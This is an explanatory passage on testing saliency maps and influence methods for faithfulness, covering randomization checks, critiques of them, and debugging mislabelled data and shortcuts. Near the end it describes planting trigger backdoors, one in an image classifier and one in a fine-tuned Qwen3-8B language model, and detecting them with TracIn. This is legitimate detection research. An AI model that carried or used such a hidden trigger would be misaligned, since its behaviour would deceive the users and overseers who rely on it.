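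Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code caused part of these failures by keeping the maps of both methods identical when the early layers changed. The bug may also have affected the near-identical maps of the hand X-ray. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer in their own tests, Guided Backpropagation's map still stayed the same. The method therefore still fails, but its maps depend on the early layers more than the 2018 pictures suggest.

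### Six pixels that explain the mixed result

Even a linear model with six pixels can reproduce the seemingly contradictory result in the last row of the table. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same attributions for such a model, since both multiply each pixel by its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
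| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Trained weights | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Random weights | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Attribution, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 | 6 |
| Attribution, random | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The three black pixels have zero attribution for both models. When the pixels are ranked by absolute attribution, starting from the least important, these three tie for the lowest place in both maps, and each gets the average rank of 2. The full rankings are (2, 2, 2, 5, 4, 6) and (2, 2, 2, 6, 5, 4). With ties, the rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks, which is 0.81 here. If the attributions keep their signs, the rankings are (3, 3, 3, 5, 1, 6) and (3, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5), and the correlation is −0.35.

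All the agreement on absolute values comes from the black pixels. For the three bright pixels alone, the correlation is −0.5. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input, so its maps are the two rows of weights. Their correlation is −0.33 on absolute values and −0.15 with signs.

The effect grows with the share of black pixels. If a share $q$ of a large image is black and the remaining attributions are unrelated, the rank correlation on absolute values is about

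$$\rho \approx \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ the value is 0.86. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, so two maps that share only their black pixels get a value of 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, pointed out this problem in *A Note about*, a response to an earlier workshop paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* had reported that networks with random and learned weights produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the MNIST experiment on 50 digits. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero as they randomized the network.

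When they ignored the signs of the attributions and left out the black pixels, the correlation fell only to about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the input. Once the gradient is effectively random, the map is the picture multiplied by random numbers. Two such maps have an average correlation of 0.42 because bright pixels tend to get large attributions in both. In this experiment, 0.42 is therefore the correlation to expect between unrelated maps from a method that multiplies by the input.

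Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method on one dataset, and they did not claim that its maps can be trusted. The full 2018 paper responded to their criticism by reporting correlations both with and without signs. The problem remains for the usual heat map, which uses absolute values and shows the digit whether or not the network has learned anything. Anyone using integrated gradients on images should therefore show positive and negative attributions in different colours. Giving all the maps the same colour scale also helps. The attributions sum to the change in the score, and in Sundararajan and Taly's experiment this sum shrank towards zero as the network became random. Readers can't see that if the software stretches each map to full brightness.

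### Why Guided Backpropagation fails

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed mathematically that Guided Backpropagation largely redraws its input. They analysed a network with one layer of $N$ random filters, a ReLU and an output layer. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ a filter and $V_i$ the output weight attached to that filter at that patch. The patch's contribution to the map is proportional to

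$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^{T} y > 0],$$

where $h(V) = V$ for the gradient and $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ for Guided Backpropagation.

The indicator keeps only the filters that respond to the patch. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to $y$ point towards it on average, and everything else about them cancels out. If the random numbers have standard deviation $c$, then

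$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^{T} y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The gradient multiplies these filters by output weights that are as often negative as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights. The remaining weights have an average above zero, so the sum is a multiple of the patch, and putting the patches back together gives the original image. The result is the same for every class because the positive weights have the same average for each one.

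The single-filter calculation in the last section showed how convolution brings out edges. According to Nie and colleagues, convolutional networks also reproduce so much of a picture because their filters are small. A filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours has only 147 numbers, so a few hundred random filters are enough for a good average. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes all 150,528 numbers in the image as input. Guided Backpropagation on such a network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. On a smaller image, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

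Training changes the Guided Backpropagation map somewhat. Trained convolutional layers block patches without the patterns they respond to, so part of the background disappears. But when Nie and colleagues randomized only the final dense layers of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the map looked much the same. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

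Sixt and colleagues found that many related methods ignore the later layers for a different reason. One of these is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. Some versions pass on only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by one non-negative matrix per layer. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one under mild conditions, $C = c\gamma^{T}$. For any starting vector $v$,

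$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{T}v),$$

which always points in the direction $c$. The starting vector contains the information about the class, and by the end it can change only the overall scale of the map. Software usually removes the scale when it draws the picture.

Vectors for different classes can become nearly parallel after a few layers. Suppose every layer multiplies by a matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the vectors for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. After two layers they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.976, and after three layers the similarity is 0.997. Matrices with both positive and negative entries don't necessarily have this effect. With columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the two vectors stay at right angles after any number of layers.

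On VGG-16, the affected methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99 with the usual settings. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. Variants of LRP still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one of them, SplitLRP, after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

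Sixt and colleagues also used a quicker check that requires no randomization. They made one map for the correct class and one for a random other class on the same picture, then compared the two. The SSIM between the maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

### Objections to the tests

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, who wrote *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, think that the choice of pictures may have produced some of the failures. An MNIST picture contains nothing but a digit. A good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do so too because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps would then be similar even if the method depended heavily on the model. To separate these explanations, they would compare trained and random networks on several tasks and average the difference:

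$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to using only ordinary tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct saliency map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random network. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, here the espresso, determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on every task. In the espresso example, its map showed only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

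This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation can depend on a model, although the researchers judged the maps by eye. It also fits Nie and colleagues' theory, because convolutional layers can learn to filter out baboons if baboons are never relevant to the task. But the experiment did not compare one network's maps for two different objects in the same picture, which is where Sixt and colleagues found LRP failing. The researchers also accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it.

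In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization. They compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which blurs the regions with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's score falls. On 1,000 photographs and three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did worse than the gradient methods under randomization but clearly better under occlusion.

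One reason is that noise scores well. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero for a method that returns new random numbers each time. Such a method gets a close to perfect score even though its maps contain no information. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise to some extent, so part of the gradient's good score may be unrelated to the model.

The other reason is that resetting the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no top layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least $K$ times as large as those of another group, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the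 chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}},$$

where the $n$ are the numbers of units in the groups. With equal groups and $K = 10$, this is about 3%.

Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones. The map barely changed, which was appropriate because the scores had largely been preserved. This is why the procedure includes a check on the scores. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization affects the maps, not to choose between two methods that both pass.

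Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. Their smooth version randomizes the model's layers starting from the input side, and it averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing maps. Averaging removes much of the noise that helps the gradient method score well on the test. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the original gap remained.

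Their efficient version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise after full randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map after randomization. If 70% of the original attributions fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomization spreads them evenly, it rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A histogram contains no positions, however. A map that moved from the bones of a hand to the corner of the X-ray without changing its mix of values would score zero.

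Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this score, reversing the 2018 order. When Hedström and colleagues disturbed the inputs and models, the revised tests were usually more consistent than the original, but often only slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the efficient version scored 0.55 to 0.74 and the original 0.52 to 0.69. All the methods they examined changed to some extent when the model became random, so all of them passed in the yes-or-no sense that Binder and colleagues recommend. This is compatible with the failures that Sixt and colleagues found, which concern the later layers. A reported pass or fail should therefore state which layers the analyst reset.

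### Text, object detectors and transformers

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. Similarity to the original attributions fell to about zero once they began randomizing. Multiplying by the input causes less trouble here than with images. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the analyst adds up the attributions for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's own pattern.

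They conclude that maps are more sensitive to the parameters for text than for images. Part of this difference comes from the measures, since they mainly used cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images. Rank correlation on the images also dropped to about zero after the first layer was reset. They advise computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On images, leaving out this multiplication roughly halved the SSIM with the original map.

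For object detectors, the test result can depend on the model as well as the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that one detector, EfficientDet-D0, gave high-quality explanations that passed the checks. An analyst who changes the model should repeat the test, even with the same explanation method.

Several recent papers run these tests on transformers, networks that exchange information between patches of an image through attention. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, randomizing the attention layers one after another destroyed the saliency maps, but the paper supports this only with example images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measured the similarity between maps before and after randomization and found it was low, though the ordinary correlation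 was higher than the rank correlation.

The choice of measure made a much larger difference in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomization, these maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation of the patches had turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, when chance would give about 0.10. For two unrelated maps with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine similarity is about

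$$\frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2}.$$

Two uncorrelated saliency maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 if their values are all positive with a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor measure for smooth, positive maps unless the analyst first subtracts each map's mean.

A test that uses absolute correlation can miss changes in a map's signs. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged.

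### What a fail and a pass allow one to conclude

A fail means that the maps contain little or no information about the layers the analyst reset, for that model and kind of input. Before accepting a fail, the analyst should confirm that the model's scores changed, that the signed and absolute rankings both stayed the same, and that the images contain more than one thing to highlight. If all three are true, the method is unsuitable for any task that depends on those layers.

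The layers a map ignores affect which tasks it can be used for. If a map ignores only the last layers, it may still show which patterns the early layers respond to, but it cannot explain why the model chose one class over another. Sixt and colleagues suggest that low-level features might be enough for brain scans of Alzheimer's disease, because these features predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. If only the absolute values fail the test, showing the signs may fix the problem.

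A pass shows only that something about the parameters affects the maps, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. A larger change in the maps does not prove that the explanation is better, because noise also scores well.

A randomized network differs from a trained one in every respect, while real tasks usually depend on smaller differences. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested such a difference in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For a second group they put it on half of each, and for a third on none. The first group clearly learned to use the watermark. These networks had a 92% chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat on pictures watermarked in the same proportions, but a 79% chance when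 the watermark was equally common on both.

The maps barely reflected this. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five methods, including integrated gradients and two kinds of LRP, gave to the watermarked area. More than 45% of the variation in that importance was explained by whether the test picture had a watermark, and at most 3% by how the network had been trained. They used absolute values, so signed maps might separate the networks better, and they did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. Even so, an analyst who relied on these heat maps would have suspected all three groups of networks of using the watermark. To find out whether a method that has passed such tests can detect a particular fault, the analyst has to build that fault into a model and see whether the maps reveal it, as researchers did in 2020.

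## Debugging: which faults a saliency map can show

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faults into models and checked whether saliency maps revealed them. They sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs the model receives after deployment. They tested four faults with about fifteen methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and Guided Backpropagation.

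### Planted backgrounds

A useful saliency map gives the background of a picture high attributions when the model relies on it. The map also has to give the background lower attributions when the model doesn't, or the engineer will suspect every model.

Adebayo and colleagues cut birds and dogs out of photographs and pasted all the birds onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background. The researchers compared the network's saliency maps for 190 pictures with two reference masks, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). The strict mask gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal, and most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it. The relaxed mask multiplies the strict one by the map that the same method draws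 for the background alone, and scores against it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Random noise scored almost exactly zero.

VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had the best score on the relaxed mask (0.98) but one of the two worst on the strict mask (0.08). The SSIM formula suggests why. VarGrad's maps tend to be nearly black apart from a few bright points. In a window where both images are black, every mean and variance is close to zero and the index becomes

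$$\frac{c_1 c_2}{c_1 c_2} = 1.$$

A black window compared with a solid white one scores $c_1/(1 + c_1)$, which is about 0.0001 with the usual constant. Some of the high scores on the relaxed mask may therefore come from areas that are dark in both images.

The relaxed mask also comes from the method under test. An edge detector would trace the same bamboo stems with and without a dog in front of them, so it could score well too. The published scores cover only the faulty model and include no comparison with a sound model's maps of the same pictures. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had not learned to use it. The 2020 result is good evidence that maps highlight a background the model relies on, but not that they ignore a background it doesn't use.

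He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, ran a similar test with aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. Their network was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone and 58% accurate on the objects alone. Integrated gradients had an SSIM of 0.25 with a mask of the background, while a variant that averages squared integrated gradients over noisy copies of each image scored 0.81. In the 2020 test, integrated gradients had the highest score on the strict mask (0.70), and squared SmoothGrad had the lowest (0.06). The ranking of methods evidently depends on the pictures, the network and how the analyst prepares the maps, so neither study shows which method is best for other data.

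In both experiments the researchers knew where to look. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is a harder task.

### Mislabelled training examples

A map can reveal a wrong label only if it looks different from the map the same picture gets when its label is right. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures of birds and dogs. They compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and the other with the wrong one. The two maps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method.

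A network that has learned to label a particular picture of a bird as a dog can still recognise the picture by its beak and feathers, the same features a correctly trained network would use. The map may correctly show where the evidence is, but it doesn't show whether the label is correct. The paper reports only SSIM for this test, so it may have missed changes in the ranking of the pixels. Even so, an engineer looking for wrong labels has no version of the model trained on correct labels to compare with.

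### Ranking training examples by their influence

Influence functions look for the error in the training data instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, a measure of the model's error on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. If $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and the model is trained again, the parameters move at the rate

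$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change. By the chain rule, the loss on a test case changes at the rate

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{T} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

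Removing an example is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the engineer can estimate the effect of deleting it without retraining.

Koh and Liang look for wrong labels without a test set by calculating each training example's self-influence, or its influence on itself. The size of this influence estimates how much worse the model would do on the example without having trained on it. Correctly labelled examples usually have low self-influence because, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, the rest of the data support them.

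Suppose five hand X-rays look nearly identical and have recorded ages of 118, 120, 120, 122 and 180 months. A model gives one estimate for all five, and its loss is half the squared error. The best estimate is the mean, 132. Here $H = 1$ and the gradient is 132 minus the recorded age. The size of each self-influence is the square of that difference, which gives 196, 144, 144, 100 and 2,304. The fifth X-ray has by far the largest. The formula predicts that removing it would lower the estimate by 48/5 = 9.6 months, to 122.4. Retraining without it gives 120. The two results differ because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in an X-ray's weight in the training loss.

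Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 training emails. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking them at random or from highest to lowest loss.

Another experiment used influence functions to explain errors that came from unrepresentative data. The model predicted which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using 20,000 patients and 127 features. Removing 20 children from the training data left only four, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's parameters, since 14 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training example. A related calculation, which measures the effect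 of changing a training example's features, pointed to the child marker. An attribution for the test patient alone could at best have identified the marker, but not the four records that caused the problem.

The sign convention for influence varies between software packages. In the formula above, a positive score means that extra weight on the example raises the test loss, whereas in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) it means that the example supports the prediction.

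### How well label-error detection works now

Influence scores detect mislabelled training examples very well on easy data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They scored each training example by its average influence on the test pictures that the network got wrong. At one threshold, they flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the correct ones. With about 1,190 flipped labels among 11,791 examples, that would be roughly 1,070 real errors and 42 false alarms. On chest X-rays, the scores for flipped and correct labels overlapped much more. In one example, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The researchers calculated the Hessian $H$ for only the last layer of that network, which may explain part of the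 difference.

How well influence scores find faulty training data also depends on the pattern of errors. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four ways of turning influence into a score. Self-influence was the best at finding random label flips, but it did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class. None of the four reliably found anomalies. When the researchers added images from another dataset to the training data, the network learned to classify them perfectly and no score separated them from the rest. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that a label-error detector will also find outliers.

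Long training causes a further problem, which Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, describe precisely. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_\theta \varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the margin between the score for that label and a weighted average of the others. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. If $p_y$ rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the first factor shrinks 500-fold. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it shrinks 250,000-fold if everything else stays the same.

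To remedy this, they divide out the size of the gradient and keep only its pattern across the parameters. They compare this pattern with the average pattern for each class, and flag an example if it fits better when relabeled as the closest other class. The table shows how well several scores separated right from wrong labels in a set of small photographs, of which human annotators had mislabeled 40%. The AUC is the chance that a random wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a random right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

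| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Self-influence, fully trained model | 0.747 |
| Loss, fully trained model | 0.757 |
| TracIn: self-influence added up over five saved versions of the model | 0.934 |
| Label swap, fully trained model | 0.965 |
| Loss after 2 of 40 passes through the data | 0.980 |

The last row is the most useful for anyone who still controls the training. Saving an early version of the model and sorting the examples by loss is simple and worked better than any of the more complicated scores in the table. The label-swap method is for engineers who have only the finished model and its data. In four demanding tests on fully trained models, it found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and 94–98% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled. It mostly missed labels that are easy to confuse.

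Confident learning, which *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes as a popular tool, uses predictions instead of gradients, comparing each recorded label with the predictions of models not trained on that example. Neither confident learning nor the method of Li, Fan and colleagues uses a saliency map. They found confident learning about as accurate as their own method on average (an AUC of 0.969 against 0.958), but it took 23 minutes and four extra training runs, compared with 14 seconds for theirs.

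### Reset parameters

A saliency method can show that part of a model has lost its learned parameters only if the resulting maps differ from those of the working model. Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascading randomization test on VGG-16 and confirmed that maps from Guided Backpropagation, some versions of LRP, and related methods such as PatternNet hardly change when the higher layers are randomized, so none of these methods is suitable for finding this fault.

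As with the damaged bone-age model, the predictions usually reveal this fault without a map, and a program can compare the parameter file with a saved copy in seconds. A map could be more useful for a fault that barely affects accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues mention a layer accidentally frozen during training and inputs prepared differently from the training data, but they did not test either.

### Unfamiliar inputs

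A model trained on one kind of picture may receive another kind after deployment. A saliency map could warn the user of this only if it looked different from the maps for familiar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues took pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST and compared each picture's map from a network trained on clothes with its maps from networks trained on other data.

| Method | Digits network: SSIM | Digits network: rank correlation | ImageNet network: SSIM | ImageNet network: rank correlation |
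|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

For the first three methods, the pixel rankings were unrelated, although the maps looked fairly similar. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily conclude that a network trained on digits understood shirts. VarGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some of the ranking as well as the visual similarity.

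The low rank correlations are less useful for debugging than they seem, because calculating them required a second network trained on clothes. An engineer with a strange input normally has only one model, and so has no correct map to compare with.

### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge models using saliency maps. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. For each question, they saw four dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

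The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The table gives the median ratings, with the mean in brackets where the paper reports it. The label fault was much more severe here than in the earlier test because the researchers randomised all the training labels rather than 10%.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
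| Trained on planted backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The paper seems to have swapped the last two medians in the bottom row. With a median of 2, at least half the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean cannot be below 1.5.

Participants also rejected a model with a reset output layer and a model shown breeds it had never trained on. In these two cases and the random-label case, most said they did so because the predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. These ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether maps help people find faults.

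The planted backgrounds are more informative. Each breed had its own background in both the training and test pictures, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, so the model could get the breeds right by using the backgrounds. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, they rated this model well below the sound one. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the faulty model. With integrated gradients, its mean rating was slightly higher than the sound model's. The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, and a dog pasted onto an odd background may look suspicious by itself, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ratings the maps caused.

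Adebayo and colleagues warn that people may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are easy to check. Most people can see that a pug is not a Saint Bernard, but few can see that a bone-age estimate is a year too high. People who couldn't judge the prediction might pay more attention to the map, but they would also find it harder to notice when the map was wrong.

### Testing a method on a fault that grows

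Tests like the one Binder and colleagues used remove the features with the highest attributions, but a study by He and colleagues found that deleting random features often lowers the model's score just as much. In one program that a model had classified as vulnerable, deleting the 20% of words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The damaged inputs no longer resemble anything in the training data, so the model's response to them reveals little about the saliency map.

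Their trend-based tests avoid this by gradually changing the model or the input and checking whether the maps change accordingly. All three tests use the Pearson correlation between two trends.

- **Growing backdoor.** The analyst trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appears, and saves versions along the way. As the model's response to the square becomes stronger, the square should take up more of the top 10% of features.
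- **Partial trigger.** The model stays fixed while the analyst adds the square to a picture piece by piece. The share of the square among the top features should rise with the probability of the chosen answer.
- **Ordinary training.** There is no planted square. The top features should change a lot while the loss is changing quickly and settle down as it levels off.

On a set of small colour photographs, integrated gradients had an average correlation of 0.62 across the three tests, and its squared and smoothed variant scored 0.71. Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records how the output changes, also scored 0.71. LIME and KernelSHAP were the weakest on larger images.

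A high correlation between the model's response and the map's coverage of the square doesn't guarantee a useful map. If the response rises from 10% to 50% to 90% while the coverage rises from 1% to 2% to 3%, the correlation is 1, but the map still misses nearly all of the square. The engineer should therefore check the coverage too. A bright square in a fixed position is also an easy fault for a map to show. The tests also need extra training and several saved versions of the model.

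### Do the findings carry over to language models?

There is some evidence that saliency maps can reveal a planted cue. In one study, He et al. added the same sentence to the end of film reviews and trained a small text network to respond to it. Integrated gradients tracked the change well, with an average correlation of 0.82 over the three trend tests. However, the network was far smaller and simpler than a current language model, and the cue was a fixed sentence. If a model relies on a writer's dialect or the length of a prompt, there is no single phrase for a map to highlight.

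The negative result for wrong labels should carry over too, because a map over the words of a prompt doesn't show which training examples influenced the output. Research on this problem traces outputs back to the training data. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that belonged to a different question. They ranked the training examples with four influence methods and measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

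The result depended heavily on which part of the output was traced. Tracing the answer's score found the wrong answers with a success of 0.64 to 0.94, but tracing the loss on the explanation reduced success to 0.11 to 0.13. The advantage reversed for mismatched explanations, where one method scored 0.596 using the explanation and 0.242 using the answer.

They also planted a backdoor that made the model give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it. TracIn ranked the poisoned examples with a success of 0.872 when applied to the answer's score, compared with 0.481 when applied to the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of examples on its list cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. That drop is much stronger evidence that TracIn found the cause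 than a plausible heat map would be.

Ordinary label errors are harder to find in text than in images. Li, Fan and colleagues tested three language models, including Qwen3-1.7B, after the models had memorised their wrong labels. The label-swap method had an average AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.949 on images. TracIn reached 0.760. The other scores that need only the finished model were barely better than guessing, at 0.53 to 0.58.

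### A working order for an engineer

1. **Name the suspected fault.** "The model relies on the metal letter in the corner of the X-ray" is specific enough to test, but "something is wrong with the model" is not. Write down what the map should show if the suspicion is true and what it should show if it is false.

2. **Check the predictions.** For the letter, cover it up in a few hundred X-rays and see how far the age estimates move. For a suspicious background, run the model on backgrounds alone, as in both of the planted-background experiments. For reset parameters, compare the file with a saved copy. For wrong labels, sort the training examples by their loss in an early version of the model, or use one of the detectors above. These checks may settle the matter without a map.

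3. **Choose a method that responds to this fault.** Train a copy of the model in which the fault is certainly present, for instance by putting the letter only on X-rays of older children. Train another copy in which the letter is equally common at every age. A method is worth using only if its maps for the two copies differ on the same X-rays.

4. **Compare with reference models.** Sound models differ from one another, so a single comparison is not enough. Suppose that the letter receives 3–8% of the total attribution in five sound models and 20% in the suspect one. If the suspect were sound as well, it would still have a one-in-six chance of ranking highest among the six. It takes 19 reference models to bring that chance down to one in twenty. The size of the gap is also informative, but an engineer with only a few reference models should treat the map as a lead and not as proof.

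5. **Repair the fault and test again.** Remove the letters from the training images, retrain the model, and check whether the errors that started the investigation have gone. If the map has changed but the errors remain, the letter was not their main cause.

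## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named yet

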